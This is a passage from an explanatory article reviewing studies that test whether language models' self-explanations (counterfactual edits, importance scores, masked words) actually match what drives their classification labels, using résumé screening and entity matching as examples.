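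This trade-off may help explain why Dehghanighobadi and colleagues found much lower validity on income even though they didn't ask for minimal edits. Their descriptions contained more features, and the valid edits from Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral 24B changed only 9% and 5% of the text. Those models may have made small edits by default. But Gemma 2 27B changed only 14% of the text and all its edits were valid, so edit size doesn't fully explain the difference.

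### Does it help to write the explanation in the original conversation?

The model can write its explanation in the same conversation as its original label, but the explanation must be tested in a new one. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of getting a counterfactual from a model before feeding it back for a new label. In the first, the model was asked to edit the input so that it would get the opposite of its earlier label. In the second, it made the edit in the same conversation as that label. In the third, it first identified the main reasons for the label and then changed the corresponding parts of the text.

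The researchers tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, on film reviews and e-SNLI. Writing the edit in the original conversation gave the highest validity in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and task. If the three methods were equally good, each would be expected to do best in about seven. This fits the idea that the original conversation contains something useful for explaining the label, though it needn't be a trace of the decision. It could be the exact classification prompt that the edit has to satisfy, which the other methods may have left out.

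Asking the models for reasons first made their edits smaller and more likely to fall on words that human annotators had marked as relevant, but less likely to change the label. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that the prompt pushed the models towards evidence that people would choose, rather than towards whatever determined the label. The lower validity may also come partly from the size of the edits, since the income experiment showed that smaller edits are less likely to change the label.

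Validity rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. The income and housing study found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its results, but the smallest model it tested had 27 billion parameters, and its task required much more precision. Small models may often fail to write a competent edit. Once a model can write one, making it larger may not help it find its own boundary.

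### Explanations of matching records

Companies often need to know whether two database records describe the same product or customer. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) tested the explanations that ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B gave for their answers on this task. For example, a model might answer that records for a Nikon D850 and a Nikon D750 don't match, but would if "D850" were changed to "D750".

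In a single response, the model gave its label, a score for the importance of each part of the records, and an edited pair that should get the opposite label. The researchers then made the proposed changes and queried the model again. They used ten datasets and three prompts: a plain one, one that asked for reasoning steps, and one with ten worked examples. The validity figures below are averages for edits to individual words. The last column shows how well the rankings of whole fields, such as "model" or "price", agreed between prompts, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship.

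| Model | Plain prompt | Reasoning steps | Worked examples | Agreement between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 73% | 76% | 78% | 0.61–0.66 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 75% | 76% | 78% | 0.31–0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 65% | 71% | 0.29–0.66 |

Even recent models proposed edits that failed about a quarter of the time. They did worse on records with 105 fields each, where 51% of ChatGPT-5's edits and 19% of Llama's were valid with the plain prompt.

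The paper also reports validity for edits to whole fields, but its figures for ChatGPT-5 and Llama are identical for every dataset and every prompt. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so one set was probably copied from the other by mistake.

Claude's rankings of the fields changed considerably with the prompt, although its edits were as valid as ChatGPT-5's. The rankings should have been more stable if they came from a fixed record of which fields mattered. But a different prompt can also change how the model reaches its label, so two conflicting rankings could each be accurate for its own prompt.

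To test the importance scores, Teofili and colleagues removed the highest-scoring parts of the records in stages and measured how quickly the F1 score fell. They then calculated the area under that curve. A smaller area is supposed to mean a more faithful explanation, but a model that starts with a low F1 score can have a small area whatever its explanations are like, which makes it difficult to compare models. On records of watches, Llama started at 0.59 and ChatGPT-5 at 0.96. It is safer to compare different explanations of the same model's labels. In those comparisons, external methods that alter the records many times and observe the labels did significantly better than the models' own explanations, but cost much more to run.

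### Using the test to find a valid explanation

A new conversation can expose a false counterfactual and can also help to find a true one. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) asked models to explain their earlier labels for film sentiment and food hazards, either by picking out words or by writing a counterfactual, with a separate chat for each kind of explanation. *Mind the Gap* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025) was a larger study, with three classification tasks and models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. In it, the selected words largely agreed with human judgement but didn't fully match what drove the labels, and some of the counterfactuals didn't change the label.

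Their remedy is to generate many counterfactuals at a high temperature, which makes them more varied, and keep one that passes the check. This was on average 16 times faster than SHAP, a standard method that estimates Shapley values by querying the model on many altered inputs. They also give a formula for how many attempts to expect. If every attempt has the same independent chance $p$ of being valid, basic probability gives the number $k$ needed for a probability $c$ of at least one success:

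$$k \geq \frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

With $p = 0.36$, roughly the average validity of minimal edits on the income task, seven attempts give a 95% chance of success. In practice, the chance will vary between inputs. If a model makes the same error about its boundary every time for a particular applicant, more attempts may not help much.

Trying more edits also increases the risk of accepting one that seemed to work only by chance. Suppose the screener's label for a borderline résumé changes by chance in 5% of runs. If seven edits have no real effect and the employer checks each one once, there is a 30% chance that at least one will seem to work. Checking the successful edit and the original résumé several more times each would expose most of these false successes.

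Teofili and colleagues similarly use a model's explanations to narrow the search done by an external method. The method searches only the parts of the records that the model most often calls important. The results were about as good as those of the full search, with up to a tenth of the computation.

These methods can give a rejected applicant a correct answer about what would have changed the decision. The answer is reliable because somebody tested it, while the model only suggested possible answers. A high pass rate after filtering is therefore not evidence that the model's first explanation would have been accurate. A valid edit also doesn't rule out other causes. The biased screener might accept the résumé if a computer science degree were added, and also if the word "women's" were removed instead, but testing the first edit would not reveal the effect of the second.

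### When the label survives without the important words

Lists of important words need a different test, because they don't specify what should replace the words. Researchers usually mask the words and ask the model to label the text again. In an example from Fayyaz and colleagues, a model labels "Two racers race on motorcycles" and "Two people are racing cars" a contradiction, and lists "motorcycles" and "cars" as the important words. When both words are masked, the model changes its label to "entailment", so the explanation passes the test.

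A model can also give the same label after every relevant word has been removed. Herrewijnen and colleagues attribute this to models that ignore the input and answer from general knowledge. The result could count against the test or against the explanation, depending on what the explanation claimed and how the model behaves when the input contains no relevant information.

Madsen and colleagues' prompt required the model to list words without which nobody could determine the label. If the model still gives the label with confidence after those words are masked, the explanation is false for that model. If the explanation was only that the words were important, it could still be true, because the remaining words may have been enough by themselves. A review that calls a film "superb" and "moving" can lose either word and stay positive. The model may also have a default answer. Suppose a model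 that screens résumés answers "no" whenever a résumé is too incomplete to judge. If it rejected a résumé, masking the cited words will leave the answer at "no", so the explanation fails the test. If it accepted a résumé, masking enough words of any kind will change the answer to "no", so the explanation passes. The scores would then depend on the default and hardly at all on the explanations.

Fayyaz and colleagues found that, before further training, the open models they tested were close to guessing on e-SNLI and on a set of factual claims, and some gave almost every input the same label. Masking words can't change the label if a model always gives the same one, and they suggest that low accuracy explains some of the inconclusive results in earlier studies. They therefore trained the open models on each task and tested them on all inputs, including mislabelled ones. The words the models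 listed when prompted were less faithful than words identified by methods that trace the label back through the network.

Masked text is also unnatural, and a model may refuse to label it or behave oddly. Madsen and colleagues partly address this with a warning about missing words, which hardly affected accuracy on complete texts, and an "unknown" option, which gave models an alternative to refusing. Their results were also similar whether the researchers or the model did the masking, which they take as evidence that masking caused no problems. This is weak evidence, because both versions contained the same unusual markers. Masking an equal number of randomly chosen words would be a better control. If the label changes just as often, the listed words matter no more than the others. Masking the whole text would show which label the model gives by default.

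Counterfactuals avoid gaps in the text, but Herrewijnen and colleagues raise the concern that a model may favour text it wrote itself, so an edited résumé could get a "yes" partly because of its style. They don't show that this has affected any of these tests. An employer can avoid the risk by replacing only the words "Bachelor in Biology" in the applicant's own résumé by hand. Editing by hand also avoids the risk that a model asked to change the degree would improve other lines too.
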